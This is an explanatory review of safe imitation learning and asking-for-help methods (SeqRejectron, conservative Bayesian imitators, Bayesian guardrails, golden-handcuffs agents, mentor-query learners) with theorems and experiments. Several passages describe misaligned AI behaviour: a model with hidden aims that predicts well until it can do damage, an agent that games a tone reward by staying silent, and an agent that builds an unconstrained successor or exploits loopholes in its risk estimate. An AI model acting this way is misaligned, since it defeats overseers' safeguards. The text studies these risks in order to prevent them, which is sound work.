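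Suppose θ is 0.05. If the base policy gives each of two replies a probability of 50% and a validator gives them 60% and 40%, the squared distance is 0.0051, and the imitator stops before its tenth reply. If one policy gives a reply a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%, the squared distance is 0.80, and the imitator stops at once. For deterministic policies, the distance is either zero or one, so any θ between zero and one gives the original rule.

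Here the theorem bounds the total variation distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's trajectories, up to the stop, by √(2θ) + 2η. This also limits harm that nobody has listed, but with the same 485 million candidates and δ = 0.05, keeping both this distance and the stopping rate in training below 6% takes about 8.8 billion demonstrations and 22 million trajectories without actions.

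The number of demonstrations needed for a target of ε grows like 1/ε⁴ in general. Goel and colleagues prove that any method that picks its base policy from the candidates needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, even for a single decision. It is an open question whether a better method could close this gap.

### What happened in simulated tasks

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version of SeqRejectron on five simulated tasks, each with a change between training and deployment. The demonstrators were neural networks that performed well before and after the change. The imitators learned from 30 demonstrations recorded before the change. When an imitator stopped, the demonstrator took over for the rest of the episode.

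The table shows how much of the reward gap between the unaided imitator and the demonstrator this closed. The researchers chose the threshold θ using only training episodes, aiming to stop in at most 5% of them, then measured the stopping rate on new episodes.

| Task | Change after training | Share of the gap recovered | Stopping rate in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
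| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

With only 30 demonstrations, the theoretical bounds guarantee nothing, so these results are evidence about the practical method, not the theorem. The method also replaced the set of all matching policies with a pool of separately trained networks. Part of its success comes from having the demonstrator act in the imitator's place. In the pendulum task, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the base policy in 96% of episodes after the change.

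Choosing the committee carefully made a clear difference only in the pendulum task. There, at a stopping rate of 5% in training, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap, while a random committee of the same size left 27%. In the other four tasks, a random committee did about as well as SeqRejectron, and so did a rule that stops when enough of the whole pool disagrees with the base policy.

Having validators that could disagree in the new contexts mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators trained in nearly the same way as the base policy recovered only 16% of the gap. Training them to disagree with the base policy on the unlabelled trajectories raised this to 51%. In an easier version of Freeway, the demonstrator took the same action in every training state. Networks trained only on those states all learned that action, so they never disagreed and the imitator never stopped. An ordinary collection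 of similar networks can all agree in a context where none of them has relevant data.

The running total was important in Space Invaders, where the demonstrator's actions varied. At a 5% stopping rate in training, it recovered 68% of the gap, while a rule that counted disagreements between the policies' most likely actions recovered 4%.

The method did worse when the change did not lead to unfamiliar states. In BipedalWalker, it recovered only 11–14% of the gap when torque fell to 60% or there was wind. After a single shove at the start of an episode, it recovered nothing, because the later states looked like those in training. In a version of Space Invaders whose demonstrator always took its most likely action, handing over late gave worse results than letting the imitator continue.

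### What a fraudster could still do

SeqRejectron's guarantee holds for any new environment, but it is an average over the demonstrator's trajectories there. If the forged letter appears in one in a million of them, the assistant may fail on it every time and still meet a 6% bound. The stopping rule is also fixed before deployment. A fraudster who tries many approaches may find one where the base policy is wrong but all the validators agree with it, and then use it repeatedly. Rejectron catches such repetition because it selects what to reject after receiving the requests.

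SeqRejectron also needs records of the demonstrator in the new environment. After the login page changes, the company could get them by letting the worker handle chats for a while. But it could then also record her replies and train on them directly. The method is most useful where the available records leave out the demonstrator's actions, as dashcam footage does, and it is of little use against a kind of fraud that nobody has yet seen.

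### When stopping does harm

The guarantees limit how often the imitator abstains in the training environment. In deployment, the limit rises by the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions of contexts, or of whole trajectories for SeqRejectron. If that distance is one, the imitator may abstain every time.

Even if an assistant declines only a small share of chats, handling them can require many people. If it handles 100 million chats and hands 1% of them to workers, the workers receive a million. At 50,000 chats per career, that would take 20 people their entire careers. A fraudster could also overload the workers by sending strange requests that the assistant declines, even though it still serves most honest customers.

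The harm done by stopping depends on the task. Goel and colleagues describe a self-driving car, trained only on dry, sunny roads, that pulls over in a blizzard. This works if there is somewhere safe to pull over, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. At the support desk, declining a refund usually does little harm, but if a thief is using a customer's account, declining to freeze it lets the theft continue. The bound on extra cost covers only what happens before the stop, so it would not include the customer's later losses.

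Goel and colleagues also bound the total loss over the whole episode when the demonstrator takes over. That bound assumes that she can take over at any moment without adding to the loss. But a driver who has been reading for an hour may need several seconds to understand the road, and a support worker who joins late must first read the chat. The imitator therefore has to hand over while the demonstrator can still rescue the task.

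Abstention can also affect some people more than others. If few recorded customers wrote in a certain dialect, the assistant may decline most chats in that dialect while serving everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where such a pattern would itself be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied data even at greater expense. A support desk could start with the declined chats, since the worker's replies to them are the demonstrations that the records lacked.

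## What is gained by acting only where all plausible models of the human agree?

When the assistant declines a chat and the worker answers it, her answer shows which models of her were wrong. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that learns this way for as long as it runs. It has no separate training phase and can start without any demonstrations. The demonstrator has to remain available, but in return the imitator's guarantee covers contexts that an adversary picks.

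### How the imitator decides

The imitator starts with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each a complete policy, and a *prior* that gives every model a positive weight. The weights add up to one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her action, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are the *posterior*. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged because they carry no information about the demonstrator.

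Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer sets. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. If the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator queries the human with the remaining probability, θ.

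Suppose the forged letter arrives when the assistant has three models of the worker, and only the least plausible one is right.

| Model | Posterior weight | Resets the password | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 90% | 10% |
| C (the worker's true policy) | 5% | 0% | 100% |

An imitator that averaged the models by weight would reset the password 92% of the time. With α = 0.01, the conservative imitator keeps all three models. The lowest probabilities the models assign are 0% for resetting and 1% for refusing, so it refuses on its own 1% of the time and asks the worker the other 99% of the time. When she refuses, Bayes' rule raises the weight of model C from 5% to 61%. A second refusal raises it to 95%.

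With α = 0.1, the imitator would drop model C, because 5% is less than a tenth of the total. It would then reset the password by itself 90% of the time. The method is safe only if α is small enough to keep the true model.

### A simulated travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations make some other set of preferences over 100 times as likely as the true one, so a single restaurant that lacks a feature the client always wants is enough to make them quit.

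Across 20 runs with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. No client needed a restaurant in most steps, so the queries were about 4% of roughly 12,300 recommendations.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the agent would have chosen a particular combination of features for the second client 22% of the time. The kept models assigned that combination probabilities from 11% to 44%. The imitator cautiously used the lowest, so it chose the combination unaided only 11% of the time.

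This was an easy test because the true model was on the list and a few dozen recommendations to a client reveal a lot about that client's preferences.

### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability, so the demonstrator's true policy must be on the list. Let w be its prior weight and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

S = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

**Theorem 1** limits the queries. If θₜ is the query probability at decision t, then

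E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ S

The sum runs over all future decisions, so queries must become rarer, though they may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million decisions. When a learner sees every outcome, the squared disagreement among its plausible models has a finite expected total, because the outcomes show which models are bad. This imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which adds another factor of θ and makes the square a cube.

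**Theorem 2** concerns the risk of dropping the true policy:

P(the imitator always keeps the true policy) ≥ 1 − α/w

The reason lies in the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. If the demonstrator takes action a with probability p(a), and the weighted average of the models gives it probability m(a), then her choosing a multiplies the inverse weight by m(a)/p(a). The average of this factor over her choices is at most Σ m(a), which is one, so the inverse weight never rises on average. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most an α/w chance of ever growing by a factor of w/α. Until the inverse weight grows that much, the true policy's weight stays above α and the imitator keeps the true policy among its plausible models.

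The other three theorems describe what happens if the imitator always keeps the true policy. **Theorem 3** is about convergence. Write qₜ(a) for the probability that the imitator takes action a by itself at decision t. Then

E[Σₜ (Σₐ |qₜ(a) − pₜ(a)|)³] ≤ S/(1 − α/w)

so the imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's.

**Theorem 4** compares whole histories. Let Q be the distribution of the first t actions and observations when the imitator runs, and P their distribution when the demonstrator takes every action. Then

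KL(Q‖P) ≤ S^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per decision tends to zero.

**Theorem 5** says that events which are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. Let b be the probability that some bad event happens within t decisions if she takes all of them. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the imitator keeps the true policy, is at most

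t²S/(27 W(z)³), where z = (t²S/b)^(1/3)/3

Here W(z) is the number that gives z when multiplied by its own exponential. This form comes from the proof, and the theorem replaces W with a slightly looser expression in logarithms. The bound shrinks towards zero as b does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/b))³.

### Why an adversary may choose the contexts

The last three theorems rest on a simple inequality. While the imitator keeps the true policy, the lowest probability among the kept models can't exceed the demonstrator's own, so the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than she would. Adding the actions that she takes when queried gives

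total probability of action a ≤ (1 + θ) × p(a)

While it keeps the true policy, the imitator can therefore at most double the probability of any action in any context, however rare. If the worker always refuses after the forged letter, p(reset) is zero and the assistant never resets the password. Even if a fraudster sends the letter 100 million times, his chance of ever succeeding is at most α/w, the bound on the chance that the imitator ever drops the true policy. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.00001, this bound is 0.1%.

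The inequality also bounds the chance of harms that the worker occasionally commits. Suppose that in every context her chance of doing something disastrous is at most one in ten billion. Over 100 million decisions, her chance of ever doing it could be as high as 1%, and the assistant's is at most 2% plus α/w.

These guarantees require no assumption about how contexts arise, because the imitator learns only from the demonstrator's actions and never has to predict the contexts. They hold even if an adversary chooses each context after seeing everything that has happened so far.

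Theorems 4 and 5 require the environment and the demonstrator to respond in the same way regardless of who took the earlier actions. Cohen and colleagues call this fairness. If customers get angry when they learn that software wrote a reply, events won't unfold as they would have with the worker, however well the assistant imitates her. The condition also fails if the worker reads the assistant's chats less carefully than her own.

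Theorem 4 puts the imitator first in the KL divergence, which rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. Ordinary training puts the demonstrator first, which still allows such actions a small probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that this can undermine a later safeguard. Suppose the worker never discloses an address, but an ordinary imitator does so once in a million chats. A developer then trains a new policy for reward and penalises its divergence from the imitator. Even if the new policy matches the imitator exactly, so that the penalty is zero, its divergence from the worker is infinite.

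The paper's experiment used an ordinary language model as the imitator. An agent played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone. When allowed to diverge from the language model by a total of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward.

The paper proposes measuring a policy's divergence from the conservative imitator instead. The imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's as long as her true policy remains among its plausible models. A policy therefore diverges from her no more than it diverges from the imitator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also holds for the demonstrator. The drawback is that the policy may have to stop or ask for help when no action fits within the limit.

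### How strong is Theorem 5?

Take two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001. Then S = 2 × 2,412 × 10⁹, or about 4.8 trillion. The bound in Theorem 5 falls below one only if

b < exp(−t^(2/3) S^(1/3))

The cube root of S is about 16,900, so even for a single decision, the theorem is informative only about events that the demonstrator causes with a probability below exp(−16,900), or about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰. For 100 million decisions, the probability must be below exp(−3.6 billion), and no real safety problem involves probabilities as small as either of these.

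For a single decision, the simple inequality is far better, since it limits the imitator's probability to twice the demonstrator's. Repeating it over t decisions gives a factor of 2ᵗ, which is about 10¹⁵ after 50 decisions. Even so, for roughly the first 14 trillion decisions, it covers events that are less extreme than those Theorem 5 covers.

Theorem 5 is weak partly because it covers every event that can be defined on a whole history. Some of these events happen only in unusual runs where the imitator makes far more queries than expected, and each query allows the probability to grow. The 2% limit in the earlier example avoids this problem by making a stronger assumption, that the worker's chance of harm is low in every context the assistant might reach.

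The travel-agency simulation shows how loose the constants are. If all the models start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so Theorem 1 would allow a query at every one of the 32,768 steps, but the imitator made 487. Theorem 2 is much more informative, because it limits the chance of ever dropping the true model to about five in a billion. The simulation suggests the method can work far better than Theorems 1 and 5 guarantee, at least when the models are easy to tell apart.

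### The prior weight of the truth

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), which the first author of the imitation paper wrote under a username, presents the method as an answer to the worry that a model with aims of its own could take over a system that only makes predictions, by predicting well until it has a chance to do damage. The conservative imitator doesn't follow such a model when the model departs from the demonstrator's behaviour, because the true policy disagrees. The model can only cause a query, and the demonstrator's answer then lowers the model's weight.

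In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano brought up how the bounds depend on w. If the developer sets α to w/100, S grows like 1/w⁴. For a policy that takes 100 bits to specify, w is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1/w⁴ is about 10¹²⁰. The total error of ordinary Bayesian prediction grows only like ln(1/w), which is 69 nats for the same policy.

Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator take the first N actions and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the posterior weight at each step is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, each step doubles the true policy's weight. About 93 such steps would raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1%.

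The remedy works poorly if the models differ only in rare contexts. Suppose the assistant has a million models that each match the worker except after one message, which is different for each model. If none of these messages has appeared yet and all the models started with equal weight, the true policy has a weight of about one in a million. α must be smaller still to keep the true policy reliably, so the assistant has to ask the worker the first time each of the million messages arrives. A prior that favours simple policies would reduce the number of queries, but it also gives less weight to the worker's true policy if she does make an exception for some message.

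### Other objections

Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on how to get one. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the true policy. Dividing α by ten makes that less likely but multiplies S by a thousand.

Realizability, the assumption that one of the assistant's models is correct, is harder to satisfy. Suppose the worker judges callers partly by their tone of voice, but the assistant's models use only transcripts. Then none of the models is right, and the posterior may settle on a single wrong one. If it does, no other plausible model remains to disagree, so the assistant stops asking and acts on the wrong model. The set of all programs includes every computable policy, but no computer can work through it. Restricting the set to fast programs makes the imitator computable in principle, though still not practical.

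Cohen and colleagues accept that no model will match a person exactly. They think it plausible that if the best model on the list rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator will rarely produce them either, but they don't prove it. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where no hypothesis fully describes the world.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* says that nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the kept models, but the paper expresses hesitation about this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The Freeway experiment of Goel and colleagues shows the danger. Networks trained on the same states all agreed in new states, and the imitator never stopped.

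Another reader objected that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers will abandon it if other methods produce more capable systems. michaelcohen agreed that imitation alone would be uncompetitive, but argued that the worry about hidden aims applies to prediction, which a planning system also needs. The same reader discussed a proposal to gain ability through repeated imitation, in which a system imitates a person, people use copies of it to do harder work, and a new system imitates the result. michaelcohen expected the bounds to carry over from one round to the next but weaken each time.

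### Bounding the chance of harm directly

The same method can estimate the harm an action would do, instead of predicting what a person would do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses models that are theories of the world, each of which predicts the probability of harm from a given action in a given context. A *guardrail* blocks the action if this probability is too high under any plausible theory.

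For example, a company wants to block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. Three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and under them the chance of harm from a password reset is 0.1%, 1% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average is 0.58%, so a guardrail based on the average allows the reset, while one based on the highest of the three estimates blocks it.

Bengio and colleagues select the plausible theories with the same threshold rule as the conservative imitator. Let w now be the prior weight of the true theory, and let α be less than δw. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times and in every context:

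true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any kept theory

The data need not be independent, so an adversary may choose the contexts here too. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted chance of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. In the example, that is again the theory that predicts 40%. But the result includes no bound on how much data is enough.

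Both rules limit the absolute chance of harm rather than comparing the system with a demonstrator, so they could block a harmful act that a careless worker would commit. Nobody has to list the harms, but the system needs data that carry information about harm. The difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues point out that a cautious guardrail keeps both theories during that time. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

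They tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average reward from each arm depended on a hidden list of ten binary values, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with its safety. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

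With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for the pessimistic rule.

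The guarantee requires an α below about 0.001 here because each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024. At larger values, the estimate still equaled or exceeded the true risk more often than the theoretical bound required. But when an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. Its good average came from less dangerous arms, so it too failed where caution mattered most.

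Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution. They also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in an imperfect risk estimate, in which case it would again be searching for the contexts where the guardrail works worst.

### Returning control to a mentor

An imitator gives up the chance to find better ways of doing a task. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make a reward-seeking agent wary of anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from a novel plan.

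The agent follows the plan with the highest expected reward as long as that expectation stays above −1. Otherwise, a trusted mentor, who may be a person, takes the next action. With L = 999, the mentor takes over whenever the agent estimates at least a 0.2% chance that the reward is about to drop permanently to −999.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of a takeover at step t is t^(−1/3), which falls to 1% by the millionth step, and each takeover lasts somewhat longer than those before. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, except in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

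The expected number of handovers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. This depends on w only through its logarithm, unlike the bounds for the conservative imitator. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 7 million handovers.

The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects a certain kind of event, and let C be a constant that doesn't depend on the event. If

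L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent never triggers the event by its own choice before a mentor has done so. Roughly, the prior takes seriously the possibility that any simple new event will bring disaster, and a large L makes that possibility outweigh any gain. But for a 30-bit event, L must be at least a billion, even if C is zero. With the same γ and w, the limit on handovers then rises to about 7 trillion.

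The theorem protects against unprecedented events but not against familiar ones becoming more frequent. If a mentor has wrongly reset a password once, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid wrongful resets, though a larger L requires more precedents before the agent can make one. The conservative imitator's bounds depend instead on how often the demonstrator does something.

Like the imitator, the agent is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly. It also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may miss achievements that no mentor could have shown it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

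## Can asking for help prevent catastrophe without a prior over models?

The conservative imitator needs a prior that gives the demonstrator's true policy reasonable weight, and no computer can run the imitator exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with a measure of similarity between contexts. Its learner asks for help when a context is too unlike those it has asked about before.

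### A product of chances

At each step, the learner sees a context and either acts or queries a *mentor*, a demonstrator who remains available and follows a fixed policy. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of these chances over all T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The learner never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

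*Regret* here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

Most results in learning theory establish only low average regret per step, which is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0045%. Even an average that falls towards zero may not help. Many standard bounds let total regret grow like √T, which allows an average risk of 1% per step over 10,000 steps and 0.1% per step over a million. The total rises from 100 to 1,000, so catastrophe becomes more certain even as the average risk falls. To keep the total risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the average risk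 per step must be about one in a million.

The mentor must also be very safe for the comparison to be informative. The worker who makes a disastrous mistake once in ten million chats has only a 0.0045% chance of avoiding one over 100 million chats. The regret therefore can't exceed 0.0045%, even for an assistant that is certain to cause a disaster.

### When advice carries over

To link one context to another, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's advice for a similar context is nearly as good as her advice for the present one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in context x and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. For some constant L and all contexts x and x′,

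|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

This assumption differs from the smoothness assumption behind the earlier bounds without queries, because it restricts the consequences of actions and lets the mentor's policy change abruptly. A worker who approves every refund up to $500 and refuses every larger one doesn't have a smooth policy. But wrongly approving a $501 refund is hardly riskier than refusing it, so her advice about a $499 refund is still nearly good enough for the $501 one.

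Without local generalization, a learner may be unable to follow even a very simple policy safely. Suppose the amounts are divided into 30,000 equal sections, and the worker treats them all alike except in one section, where she does the opposite. A single wrong action is fatal. A learner that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps has at most a 3.3% chance of asking about the exceptional section, although about 33 requests will fall in it. If the learner treats every section it hasn't asked about as ordinary, the first of those requests is fatal. If it guesses at an exception, it almost certainly picks the wrong section. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the chance of catastrophe approaches one for any learner that asks for help on a fraction of steps that approaches zero, even when the contexts are independent random draws.

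The forged letter is such an exception. Local generalization can hold for it only if the distance measure places the letter far from the messages that warrant a reset.

### Why local generalization is not enough

A second theorem shows that catastrophe can be nearly unavoidable even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor. If the share of steps on which a learner asks for help goes to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches one, even if it knows L and the whole list of contexts in advance.

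The proof again divides the range of contexts into equal sections, but now a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The wrong action adds no risk at the edges of a section, and the added risk rises steadily towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Because the added risk is zero at every edge, the right action can differ between neighbouring sections without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

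For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1 and a range of contexts of length one. The queries reach at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, the learner can only guess, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000, but these risks add up to about 11. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

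If there were too few sections, the queries would cover them all, and if there were a million, each mistake would add so little risk that the learner would avoid catastrophe about 88% of the time. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but slower than T, which is always possible if the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

### Following a policy and checking for precedents

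The construction needs mentors whose policies become more complicated as T grows. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, Plaut and colleagues show that a fairly simple algorithm succeeds.

The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each an equal weight. At random steps, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy whose action differs from hers. At the other steps, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight, then searches its stored queries for the context nearest to the current one in which the mentor took the same action as this policy. If that context is farther away than a set threshold, the algorithm queries the mentor and stores her answer. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action.

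A precedent counts only if it involves the same action. If the policy proposes approving $401, a nearby case in which the worker refused $400 does not support the approval.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the threshold limits how much risk each mistake adds. Suppose contexts vary in one dimension and T is a million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes and uses a threshold of 0.0001. By local generalization, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.01 when L = 1. The algorithm also queries at random in 10% of steps, which accounts for most of its 100,000 queries.

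In n dimensions, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives these rates for a million steps, again without constants or logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks for help about 72% of the time, and the bound still allows a large chance of catastrophe. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. These figures omit some factors, and including the logarithm of T alone would raise the one-dimensional figure from 0.01 to 0.14. The algorithm also has to reweight every policy on its list after each random query. For a refund policy with two unknown limits, the list could contain up to 170 billion policies at this accuracy.

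The regret shrinks as the planned run gets longer because the learner uses a stricter threshold from the start of a longer run. The learner doesn't become safer as a run goes on, since each step can only add risk.

### How complex the mentor may be

The theorem requires the policy class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension* if an adversary picks every context. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees the right answer after each guess. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary is smoothed, meaning it can choose only a spread-out distribution of contexts.

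Even a single unknown refund limit has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary who picks exact amounts can force a mistake every time. Yet queries and local generalization make this case manageable. For contexts in one dimension, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm, which divides the range into g equal intervals, asks once in each interval where a request falls, and copies the answer for later requests there. Once an interval has received T/g requests, the algorithm splits it in half. One half still contains the earlier query, so the algorithm asks again only when a request falls in the other half. Mistakes happen only in intervals that contain the limit, and each costs at most L times the interval's length. The lengths halve with every split, so the costs have a finite sum. The regret is at most

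2LKT/g²

where K is the number of stretches within which the mentor's action stays the same, here two. If amounts run from 0 to 1, the algorithm makes at most 5g queries.

For 100 million requests, L = 1 and g = 200,000, this means at most a million queries, or 1% of requests, and a regret of at most 0.01. These figures include all constants and hold even if a fraudster picks every amount, but the guarantee covers only contexts that differ in a single number. It is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against an unrestricted adversary.

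### When actions change what comes next

Regret in this model compares the learner and the mentor on the same contexts. If the learner has driven into a dead end, it is compared with a mentor in the same dead end, even though she would never have gone there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the learner and the mentor start from the same point and follow their own paths. It also requires more than safety, since the learner must earn nearly as much total reward as the mentor.

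The "Heaven or Hell" example shows why a learner needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't find out on its own which is which without trying one.

The proof starts with any standard method that learns from seeing the right answer after every guess, but gives it only the answers to random queries. It then adds the rule of asking when there is no close precedent, and finally shows that the resulting learner also earns high reward. The safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including functions that count drifting into worse states than the mentor's as harm. If the total harm is at most r, the learner loses at most about r of the maximum reward at each step, or rT over the whole run.

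This version assumes that following the mentor's advice for a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. For a million steps, the number of queries falls to about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten, while the bounds on the regret for catastrophe weaken slightly, to 0.03 and 0.53. The shortfall in reward is at most about 3% of the maximum in one dimension and 53% in ten, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

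High dimensions remain the main obstacle, because the learner must ask about enough contexts to cover the space. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies a similar choice between guessing and asking an expert, where each user's question is a point in an embedding space. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and even in 100 dimensions the rate for the 2025 algorithm is about 930,000 queries in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting from recorded demonstrations, which could remove the need to cover the whole space with queries.

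### Robots that ask for help

Roboticists were already using similar rules, without guarantees of this kind. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained several networks on the same demonstrations and let the expert act whenever the networks' proposed actions differed too much or their average was too far from the expert's choice. On a simulated pendulum, the disagreement rule kept the imitator near recorded states. A rule that only compared the imitator's actions with the expert's let it act in dangerous regions too, where the two happened to agree.

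The disagreement rule relies on experts staying well away from danger, so that unfamiliar states are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a task requires passing close to danger. For example, a robot may fail to thread a ring over a peg even after seeing many demonstrations.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) makes a robot ask for help in unfamiliar states, and also in familiar ones where it estimates a low chance of completing the task. The operator chooses a target rate of requests, such as 1% of steps, and the method sets one threshold for unfamiliarity and one for risk of failure so that about that share of past states would have exceeded each. In simulated ring-threading, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs alone and in all 20 runs with help. Ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded in 24 of 100. A real robot that routed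 a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help.

The person did more of the work than the small budget suggests. In the ring-threading runs with help, the robot asked 1.35 times per run on average, but the person then took about 20% of all the actions. The perfect scores are also weak evidence about rare failures, since 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

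*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes between a robot that doesn't know what the user wants and one that can't do it. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of actions, a learned model predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model judges which outcomes fit the instruction. Conformal prediction then selects a set of options meant to contain every correct one at least 85% of the time. If the set contains one workable option, the robot acts. If it contains several, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take control.

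The table shows human intervention as a share of the steps in a run, with each clarifying question counted as one step.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | A person watches and steps in | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

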